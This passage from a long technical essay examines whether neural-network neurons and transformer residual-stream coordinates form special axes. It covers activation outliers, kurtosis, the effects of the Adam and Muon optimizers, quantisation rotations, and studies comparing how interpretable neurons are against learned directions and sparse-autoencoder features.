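Researchers could train many copies of a large model, find the neurons that have counterparts in the other copies, and remove them. For comparison, they would also need to remove an equal number of neurons without counterparts but with similar weights and activity, since neurons with larger weights and activity are likely to matter more whether or not they recur. If the recurring neurons accounted for most of the performance, it would be reasonable to conclude that the networks share a common basis. If they accounted for only a few per cent, the neuron axes would be special within each network but mostly a matter of chance.

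The same experiment should include directions that combine many neurons. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in image networks and found some that recur across different architectures and tasks. If such directions recurred far more often than neurons in the same layers, and removing them did at least as much damage as removing neurons, the networks would share the directions rather than the neurons.

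## Why the transformer's residual stream has special coordinates

Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function fixes the neuron axes. The residual stream has no such function. A block reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, does its computation, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds that to the stream. If the stream holds the vector x, the block changes it to

x + W₂f(W₁x),

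where f is everything the block does between the two matrices. To rotate the stream by a matrix R, we replace W₁ with W₁R⁻¹ and W₂ with RW₂. The block then produces

Rx + RW₂f(W₁R⁻¹Rx) = R(x + W₂f(W₁x)),

which is the old result, rotated. If we make the same change in every block, in the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors and in the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions, the model's output stays the same. As in a linear network, the weights absorb the rotation.

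So the architecture gives almost no reason to expect single coordinates to be special, and a strong feature should be spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 60 in a random direction would typically change each coordinate by about 60/√1,280, or 1.7.

### A few very large coordinates

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis et al., 2022) found that some coordinates in real transformers have values up to 20 times larger than those in the others. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, one stretch of text produced about 150,000 of these outliers, all in the same six coordinates. They appeared in every layer and at about 75% of positions in the text.

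The models also depended on the outlier coordinates. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

Something must be breaking the symmetry for the large values to lie along single coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause, rather than for what these coordinates do. They studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

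### Measuring special axes with kurtosis

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. (Independent component analysis uses it to separate mixed signals.) For numbers X with mean μ, the kurtosis is

E[(X − μ)⁴] / (E[(X − μ)²])²,

where E means the average. Here the numbers are the coordinates of one activation vector. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width, and "excess kurtosis" is the kurtosis minus 3. If one coordinate out of 1,280 is 60 and the rest are about 1 in size, the kurtosis is about 700.

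If features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be close to 3. We can generate a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from the same bell curve and rescaling the vector, because rotating a vector of such draws doesn't change its distribution. An activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Sums of bell-curve variables also follow a bell curve, so the coordinates should too, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

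In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features that lie along the axes could themselves follow a bell curve.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream's values before they enter a block, was one suspected cause. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with a single scale for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, but its outliers were at least as extreme.

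Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the model with the modified normalisation, its loss barely changed, and it varied much more between different random starting weights.

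Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applied the same rotation when it read the stream and undid it when it wrote its result back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the blocks work in |
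|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as with no rotation |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The outliers followed the coordinates of the blocks' weights, not those of the stream. They were much weaker when the blocks had no coordinates in common, so they seem to build up because many layers favour the same axes. The models performed equally well, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream to work.

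This left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Elhage and colleagues trained their models with Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They attributed the special coordinates to Adam only tentatively, since a mechanism they hadn't thought of could also be involved.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Suppose W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and G is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If a matrix R rotates the stream, the rotated copy of the network has weights RW and gradient RG. If an optimizer has no preferred axes, its update for the copy must be R times its update for the original.

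Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts ηG from the weights W, where G is the gradient and η is the learning rate. For the rotated copy, the same step gives RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG), so the copy remains a rotated version of the original after every step. If neither the random starting weights nor anything else in the model has preferred axes, SGD therefore cannot favour one coordinate over another.

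Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the sum of the second's square root and a tiny constant ε. At the first step, ignoring ε, this divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by its gradient's sign. Rotating the gradient before taking signs generally gives a different result from rotating afterward.

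Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the gradient as a matrix. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ contains only stretching factors. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ as its update. If the stream is rotated by R, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes RUΣVᵀ, so the update becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original update rotated by R. The same holds for matrices that read from the stream, except that the rotation acts on V. Muon applies this step to a running sum of gradients, which rotates in the same way.

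For a matrix with one column and two rows, Muon rescales the gradient to length 1. The table compares the first updates, before multiplying by the learning rate, using the gradient (10, 5) and the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which turns this gradient into (2, 11).

| Optimizer | Update from (10, 5) | That update, rotated | Update from (2, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | (2, 11) |
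| Adam | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) |
| Muon | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.18, 0.98) | (0.18, 0.98) |

The last two columns agree for SGD and Muon but not for Adam.

The difference between Adam and Muon can persist until the end of training. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) studied a small regression problem in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, using a simplified Adam that keeps only the signs of the gradients. Suppose two weights start at zero and must map the input (3, 1) to the output 1. By their formulas, Muon ends at (0.3, 0.1), which points the same way as the input, while the simplified Adam ends at (0.25, 0.25), on the diagonal between the axes.

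This shows that Adam can favour particular axes, but it doesn't explain why Adam produces huge activations. In the regression problem, Adam even makes the weights more equal.

### Changing the optimizer

Elhage and colleagues didn't pursue the question further, but two other researchers trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps.

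This is strong evidence that Adam causes the special coordinates, at least in a tiny model. The experiment is hard to repeat at scale because SGD trains larger language models poorly. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left SGD out of the language experiments in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* for this reason.

Another option is to run Adam in different coordinates. He, Noci and colleagues tried this with the optimizer SOAP in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. SOAP rotates the weights into coordinates suited to the recent gradients, runs Adam there and rotates back. They measured kurtosis from each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, so a model with no outliers scores 1. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from Adam to SOAP cut this score from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. *From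 Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which also computes Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates, and found that it effectively eliminated the outliers.

Low kurtosis in the ordinary coordinates could also mean that the outliers have moved to other axes, as they did in the shared rotation model. Even so, if Adam had nothing to do with the outliers, it would be hard to explain why rotating Adam removes them from the ordinary coordinates.

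Adam is only part of the explanation. He et al. found fewer outliers when they lowered the learning rate or raised ε, which makes Adam's step sizes less dependent on each weight's past gradients. They also greatly reduced the outliers while still using Adam, by removing the usual normalisation layers and making other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the modified design's kurtosis score stayed below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design, and the loss was about the same.

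This seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, but they had removed only the parts of it that depend on the coordinates. Their modified version still divided the stream by its overall size, which cannot favour an axis by itself but could help an outlier grow once Adam has favoured its axis. He and colleagues likewise attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation and Adam-like optimizers.

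### Models trained with Muon

If Adam is the main cause, switching to Muon should remove most of the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using 1.4-billion-parameter models each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
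| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

Muon made little difference while Adam still trained the embeddings, probably because embeddings enter the stream first, so any outliers in them can spread through the whole model. Using Muon for the embeddings as well helped much more but still left large outliers.

The two changes to the architecture were a single learned scale in each normalisation layer and an extra matrix next to the embeddings that can spread large values over many coordinates. Neither was enough by itself. With both, the excess kurtosis stayed near zero, even when Park and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens.

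The coordinates apparently became special for several reasons, and removing one left the others in place. That would also explain why a single normalisation scale didn't help Elhage and colleagues, who were still using Adam. However, Park and colleagues did not report a model with Adam and both architectural changes, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about separating the optimizer's effect from the architecture's.

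Muon has since become common for training large language models. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, among the models trained with it. But developers typically still use Adam for the embeddings, and in Park and colleagues' tests, models trained with that combination still had most of the outliers. So a model trained with Muon may still have special coordinates.

Later comparisons are less clear. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two and about the same on two. This is a weak test, because fine-tuning starts from weights that may already produce outliers. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon spreads activations more evenly over perpendicular directions than Adam does, but their measure stays the same under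 any rotation, so it can't detect special coordinates.

### How quantisation uses rotation

Engineers care about outliers because of quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. In a common 8-bit scheme, the value with the largest magnitude determines the spacing of the levels. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives an example with ten values, the largest of which in magnitude is −67. The levels are then about 0.53 apart, so −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 all become 0, while −0.28 and −0.38 both become −0.53. Without the outlier, the levels would be about 0.02 apart and quantisation would preserve nearly all the values.

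Dettmers and colleagues solved this by storing the few outlier coordinates with 16 bits and the rest with 8. Later methods use the freedom to rotate the stream. QuaRot applies a random rotation whose matrix entries all have the same size, so in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a value of 60 in one coordinate changes each rotated coordinate by only about 0.94. Much of the rotation can be built into the weights in advance, but some has to be done while the model runs. SpinQuant is similar but learns its rotations. When Park and colleagues rounded their Adam-trained model to 4 bits, its perplexity was over 14,000 with simple rounding, 16.6 with QuaRot and 14.9 with SpinQuant.

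A model that quantises well doesn't necessarily have fewer special axes, though. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and Alistarh, 2025) found that kurtosis did not predict how much quantisation degraded models trained with different optimizers.

### Large does not mean meaningful

An outlier is evidence of a special axis, but not of an interpretable one. Kurtosis depends only on the sizes of the coordinates and takes no account of the inputs that produced them. Suppose a coordinate is −60 for every input. It is an extreme outlier, yet it carries no information about the text. (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, uses "privileged" in a different sense, for information that a model can report and reason with, not for special axes.)

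A constant coordinate can still be important. If a neuron in the next block gives it a weight of 0.1, the coordinate adds −6 to that neuron's input, and ReLU then keeps the neuron off unless its other inputs add up to more than 6. Dettmers speculates that outliers work somewhat like this, helping the model remove features that are irrelevant in context.

This is why we can learn little about what outliers mean from the damage caused by zeroing them. Zeroing a coordinate that is always −60 removes a constant that other weights have adapted to. It can also disturb normalisation. If the other 1,279 coordinates are about 1 in size, zeroing the outlier before normalisation nearly doubles them afterwards, because the outlier accounts for so much of the vector's length. A better test would fix the coordinate at its average value, which would show whether the model uses the coordinate's changes from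 one input to another.

Researchers also disagree about whether the outliers have a function. *S2D* (2026) concludes that their extreme size is mostly a side effect of Adam. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studied a related kind of outlier, huge values that appear mainly at the first token of a text. It gave models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers formed again there. The paper takes this as evidence that they have a function.

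Both explanations could be partly right, because a model may need the function that the outliers serve without needing a special coordinate for it. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, often direct most of their attention to the first token when they have little to contribute. Park and colleagues found this pattern even in their outlier-free model, where the activations involved were spread over many coordinates, although some researchers had thought that the pattern caused the outliers. Before rounding to 4 bits, that model also scored about as well as the Adam-trained one on standard benchmarks (41.4 against 41.5).

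For interpretation, the outliers are probably a limited exception to the rule that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. In Elhage and colleagues' model, they made up at most about 5% of a typical layer's coordinates. McCann found that one rotation translates directions between separately trained models, which suggests that most of the stream's content isn't tied to particular axes. Recomputing the kurtosis without the outlier coordinates would test this. If the kurtosis fell to about 3, there would be little reason to interpret the remaining coordinates individually.

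## Whether single neurons are easier to interpret than other directions

The neuron axes can matter to a network's computation even if people can't interpret them, so researchers have tested interpretability separately. The first tests used image classifiers, because people can quickly see whether a set of pictures has something in common.

### Neurons against random directions

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) noted that this treats the neurons as a special basis. They also tried the method with random directions, collecting the images whose activation vectors reached furthest along each one.

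Szegedy and colleagues tested a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In both, the images that most strongly activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. In the digit network, for example, one neuron responded to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons. But they judged the images by eye and gave no counts, so they could have missed even a fairly large difference.

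In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each unit (a filter), they marked the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those parts with the parts labelled as each concept.

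The score is the area that the unit and the concept both cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a unit marks 100 pixels, "dog" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a loose requirement. A layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its units detected.

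Zhou, Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. The smaller the rotation, the less the number fell. It also fell when they repeated the full rotation ten times on two other versions of AlexNet.

Rotation made the layer much harder to interpret but no less useful to the network, because the rotated activations contained the same information as the originals. When the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Brown and colleagues found lasting damage from rotation because they rotated the values before ReLU, which then discarded information. In this experiment, the rotation came after ReLU, so the next weight matrix could undo it.

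### How the two studies could disagree

The two studies looked at different ranges of activation. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to buses, and the activation along a random direction is 0.8 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.6 times the second's. Five dog images activate the dog neuron at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and five bus images activate the bus neuron at the same levels. Along the random direction, the dog images score 8, 7.2, 6.4, 5.6 and 4.8, and the bus images score 6, 5.4, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.6. The top three images all show dogs, so the direction looks like a dog detector, but three of the eight images that score above 4.5 show buses.

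Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top few images, while Zhou, Bau and colleagues used a much larger share of the data. In their results, the top images for one rotated direction seemed to show heads very consistently, but over the whole data set that direction scored lower than the best single neuron for heads.

The list of concepts may also account for some of the gap. A direction that tracks a loop at the lower left of a digit is meaningful, but a count of labelled concepts would miss it because such a loop has no everyday name. If random directions often track such patterns, the count underestimates how interpretable they are. Even so, the 80% drop is good evidence that this layer's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions.

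Top images can mislead about neurons as well. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread quite evenly over all its inputs. A label that fits only the highest activations therefore leaves out most of what the neuron does.

### Do readable neurons matter?

Readable neurons might not be important ones. To test this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity,

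(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

Selective units were no more important than the others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 classifier it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. These results suggested that researchers who study highly selective neurons might be studying the wrong ones.

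Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered average accuracy across 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The average barely changed because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

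Class selectivity again predicted the overall damage poorly, but it helped predict the damage to the worst-affected class. The two studies are compatible because a selective neuron usually matters a lot for a few classes and hardly at all for the rest.

With 365 classes, however, removing almost anything will seem to harm one of them by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions, one at a time, from AlexNet and from a newer classifier, ResNet18. Removing a neuron generally harmed its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment had no such comparison, so this result strengthens the case for neurons as causal units. It doesn't show that neurons are the best units, because a random direction takes a little from every neuron and is a weak baseline.

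Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a unit from a trained network has little effect if other units carry the same information, even when that information is essential. They also argued that removal cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers selectivity.

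*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool the network), while lowering it made them more robust to naturalistic changes. The paper also found that selective neurons are important for learning in the first few passes through the data.

A neuron can be easy to interpret without being very selective for one class. Suppose a neuron detects wheels and fires equally for four of ten classes, and not for the rest. Its average for the other nine classes is a third of its maximum, so its class selectivity is only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they studied selectivity for classes and not for features in general. Zhou, Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence that interpretable neurons matter. They also scored units by how well each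 one matched a labelled concept, as in the 2017 study. Removing units that matched a concept better tended to do more harm to the worst-affected class, although this link was weaker than the one with class selectivity.

### Neurons against chosen directions

If some directions are easier to interpret than neurons, a random rotation is unlikely to find them. It is better to compare neurons with directions chosen to fit the activations. Dey, Taylor and colleagues used principal components in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

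In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, it takes 2,782 neurons but only 42 principal components to account for 80% of the variance in the activations. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

Neither result is surprising. The first 42 principal components capture at least as much variance as any other set of 42 perpendicular directions, so the neurons could not have captured more. Removing those components also removes more of the activations, which would tend to do more damage whatever the components represent.

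Dey and colleagues' user study is better evidence about readability. For each neuron or principal component, 22 participants saw two strips of images, one ordered along that direction and one shuffled, and had to pick the ordered one. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' view that all directions are equally good, but it's compatible with the rotation test, because principal components come from a specific rotation rather than a random one.

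Still, a direction can show gradual change without having a single meaning. One that ran from sunlit forests to cities at night could easily pass this test, even though it mixes the kind of place with the time of day.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compared more alternatives. The researchers grouped activation vectors that pointed in similar directions and used the centre of each group as a new direction. They scored each direction automatically by how similar the five images that activated it most looked. In an early layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the group centres scored higher than the neurons, the principal components and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. However, this kind of image comparison agreed only moderately with people's judgments. The score may also favour the group centres, because it rewards similar images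 and the centres come from grouping similar activations.

### A larger test with people

The largest of these studies, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), collected 16,835 responses from 481 people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, along with nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time, and the choice should be easy if the neuron or direction has one clear meaning.

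The study used 80 neurons from each of two photograph classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten non-negative directions from the whole layer's activations for those images, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. People found these learned directions consistently easier to interpret than the neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

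Colin and colleagues also measured how close each learned direction d was to a single neuron, using

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here p is the number of neurons, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. With four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's. Comparing the two networks by their neurons therefore did not reveal that ResNet50 was easier to interpret when participants judged learned directions.

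The way the researchers chose the directions favours them over the neurons, though. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs in 200 of its top 300 images and to buses in the other 100. The chosen direction will probably track dogs, and people will find it easier to recognise than the neuron, but it leaves the response to buses unexplained. The study shows that these layers contain directions that are more readable than their neurons, but not that a complete description of a layer using such directions would be easier to understand than one using neurons.

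### Language models and the return of the neuron

Early work on sparse autoencoders reached a similar conclusion about language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic learned a dictionary of directions from the neurons of a small language model. One of them rated 162 neurons and dictionary directions and found the directions substantially more interpretable. Colin and colleagues point out that this was a single rater's judgment. Even so, many researchers came to believe that individual neurons were not worth interpreting.

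Arora and colleagues challenged this belief in 2026, but they measured how large circuits were, not how readable their parts were. Their main test was the subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B ("The parents are", "The parent is"). Each example paired a sentence opening that needs a singular verb with one that needs a plural verb. Some of the four sentence templates put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

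They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit. They then scored the circuit in two ways. Let m be the size of the model's preference, measured as the difference between its scores for the two verbs:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the full model − m with nothing working)

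completeness = (m with everything but the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the full model − m with nothing working)

A unit that is "not working" stays fixed at its average activation. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and this margin falls to 1 point when every unit is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a margin of 1.4, the circuit's completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the units outside it should not be able to do the task.

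Circuits of MLP activations are a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. A large gap is plausible because one active neuron can change thousands of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit made of coordinates needs many of them to reproduce the neuron's effect. Earlier comparisons often used MLP outputs to represent "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders.

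### Why the attribution method matters

Using MLP activations nearly closed the gap with sparse autoencoders. The rest of the gap came from how the researchers estimated each unit's effect.

Testing every possible circuit would take too long, so researchers use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as a unit's activation changes. They estimate a unit's effect by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its activations for the two sentences. The gradient can vary a lot between those two activations, so a standard method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between them, but the result can be noisy in deep networks.

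Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the input sentence, then calculates the gradients from this simplified model. Llama's gated neurons need an extra correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12, although their product is 6. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6.

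With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the sparse autoencoders. A neuron that matters at two positions in a sentence counts twice. RelP helped the sparse autoencoders for MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those for the residual stream. The simplification affected only the choice of units, because the researchers tested every circuit in the original model.

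The size of a circuit depends on the search method as well as the basis. If a method misjudges the effects of neurons, it will include unnecessary ones in the circuit, and neurons will look like worse units of analysis than they are.

The results held in several variations of the experiment. Neurons still had an advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers searched for circuits using single sentences instead of pairs. In Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, circuits of MLP activations were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and about as small as those from sparse autoencoders. Giving the autoencoders a larger dictionary made little difference.

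### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. They traced the neurons that a version of Llama trained for conversation used on 50 such questions.

For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for Dallas and one for saying the name of a capital. Earlier researchers had found similar groups in a different model, using directions from a learned dictionary.

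The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen number. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron in the group for saying a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

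This is good evidence that some neurons in a large language model have specific, understandable roles. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their readable descriptions and set the other 234 aside. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every task they studied. Those neurons may matter a lot to the model, but studying them reveals little about how it answers this particular question.

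### A small circuit can still be hard to read

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with two possible answers and sentences built from templates. Finding 200 neurons that control it is useful, but we still have to work out what those neurons do.

Some neurons are fairly easy to interpret, such as one in layer 17 that fires for plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to describe, such as one in layer 30 that is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. It may track singular nouns and pronouns, but its positive and negative activations seem to have different functions. Many of the automatic descriptions, such as "tokens indicating actions, thoughts, or states", are too vague to explain much.

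A clear description of a neuron can still miss what the neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. In about 99% of comparisons between a random sum ending in 7 and a random sum ending in another digit, one neuron in layer 28 had a larger effect for the sum ending in 7. Yet its automatic description is about years such as 2017 in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. The year 2017 is a clue to the 7, but readers would probably not guess from the description that the neuron helps with addition.

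Circuits made of neurons are also hard to read because they can have so many connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links between the 1,000 most important neurons in the subject-verb task to get above 80% faithfulness. They suggest grouping neurons and improving the descriptions to make such circuits easier to read. Grouping may help a lot, but a group of neurons that works together is close to being a direction across several neurons.

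### Training networks to have simpler neurons

How easy single neurons are to interpret depends partly on how researchers train the network. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values over a batch of inputs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of concept detectors, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, also spread information about each class over more units.

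Other training methods tend to have the opposite effect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero at the points where layers compute or exchange information.

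Limiting the number of connections favors storing each concept in a single neuron. If three later neurons use a concept that has its own neuron, three connections are enough. If the concept is spread over four neurons, each later neuron may need four connections, for a total of 12. The limit also distinguishes the coordinates of the residual stream from other directions. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns a pair of weights such as (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which uses two connections instead of one.

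Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects that a string has started. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which are needed for the task.

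The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model appears to detect whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting what a model does on new inputs is much better evidence that a circuit has been understood than giving it a plausible label.

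Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, harder tasks use some concepts that are spread over several neurons, each of which also does other things, possibly because a little superposition is useful.

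*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers had an explanation that passed its tests, which was not true of ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparse training makes a network's own parts easier to understand, and suggests that ordinary training leaves them much more entangled.

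Gao and colleagues have started to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to output the other mark. But the translated change is a direction in the ordinary model's activations, usually spread over many coordinates, so the method doesn't make that model's neurons easier to interpret.

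### What a fair test would need

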